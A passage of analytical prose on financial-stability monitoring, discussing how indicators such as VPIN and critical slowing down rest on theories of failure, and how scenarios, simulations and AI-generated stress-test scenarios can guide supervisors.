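All the indicators in this section depend on a theory of failure. VPIN assumes that one-sided trading drives market makers away, critical slowing down assumes that the system weakens gradually, and the monoculture index assumes that predictions reinforce themselves. Each can miss failures that happen in other ways. Training an AI system to find the pattern in past data does not avoid this problem. Danielsson argues that AI is least informed about the decisions that matter most because crises provide so little data.

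Scenarios and simulations can show supervisors what to monitor. For example, a test of the ten managers shows that the number of thresholds near 5% matters, so a supervisor can then track that number. Similarly, after its first system-wide exercise, the Bank of England used newer data on hedge funds' borrowing to update its estimate of the damage.

Monitoring can also supply scenarios for stress tests. Breeden suggests that AI agents could combine many kinds of current data to generate failure scenarios, possibly using a simulated copy of the financial system. If a register showed that most firms had moved to one supplier's model, testers would have a scenario to run well before prices showed anything unusual.
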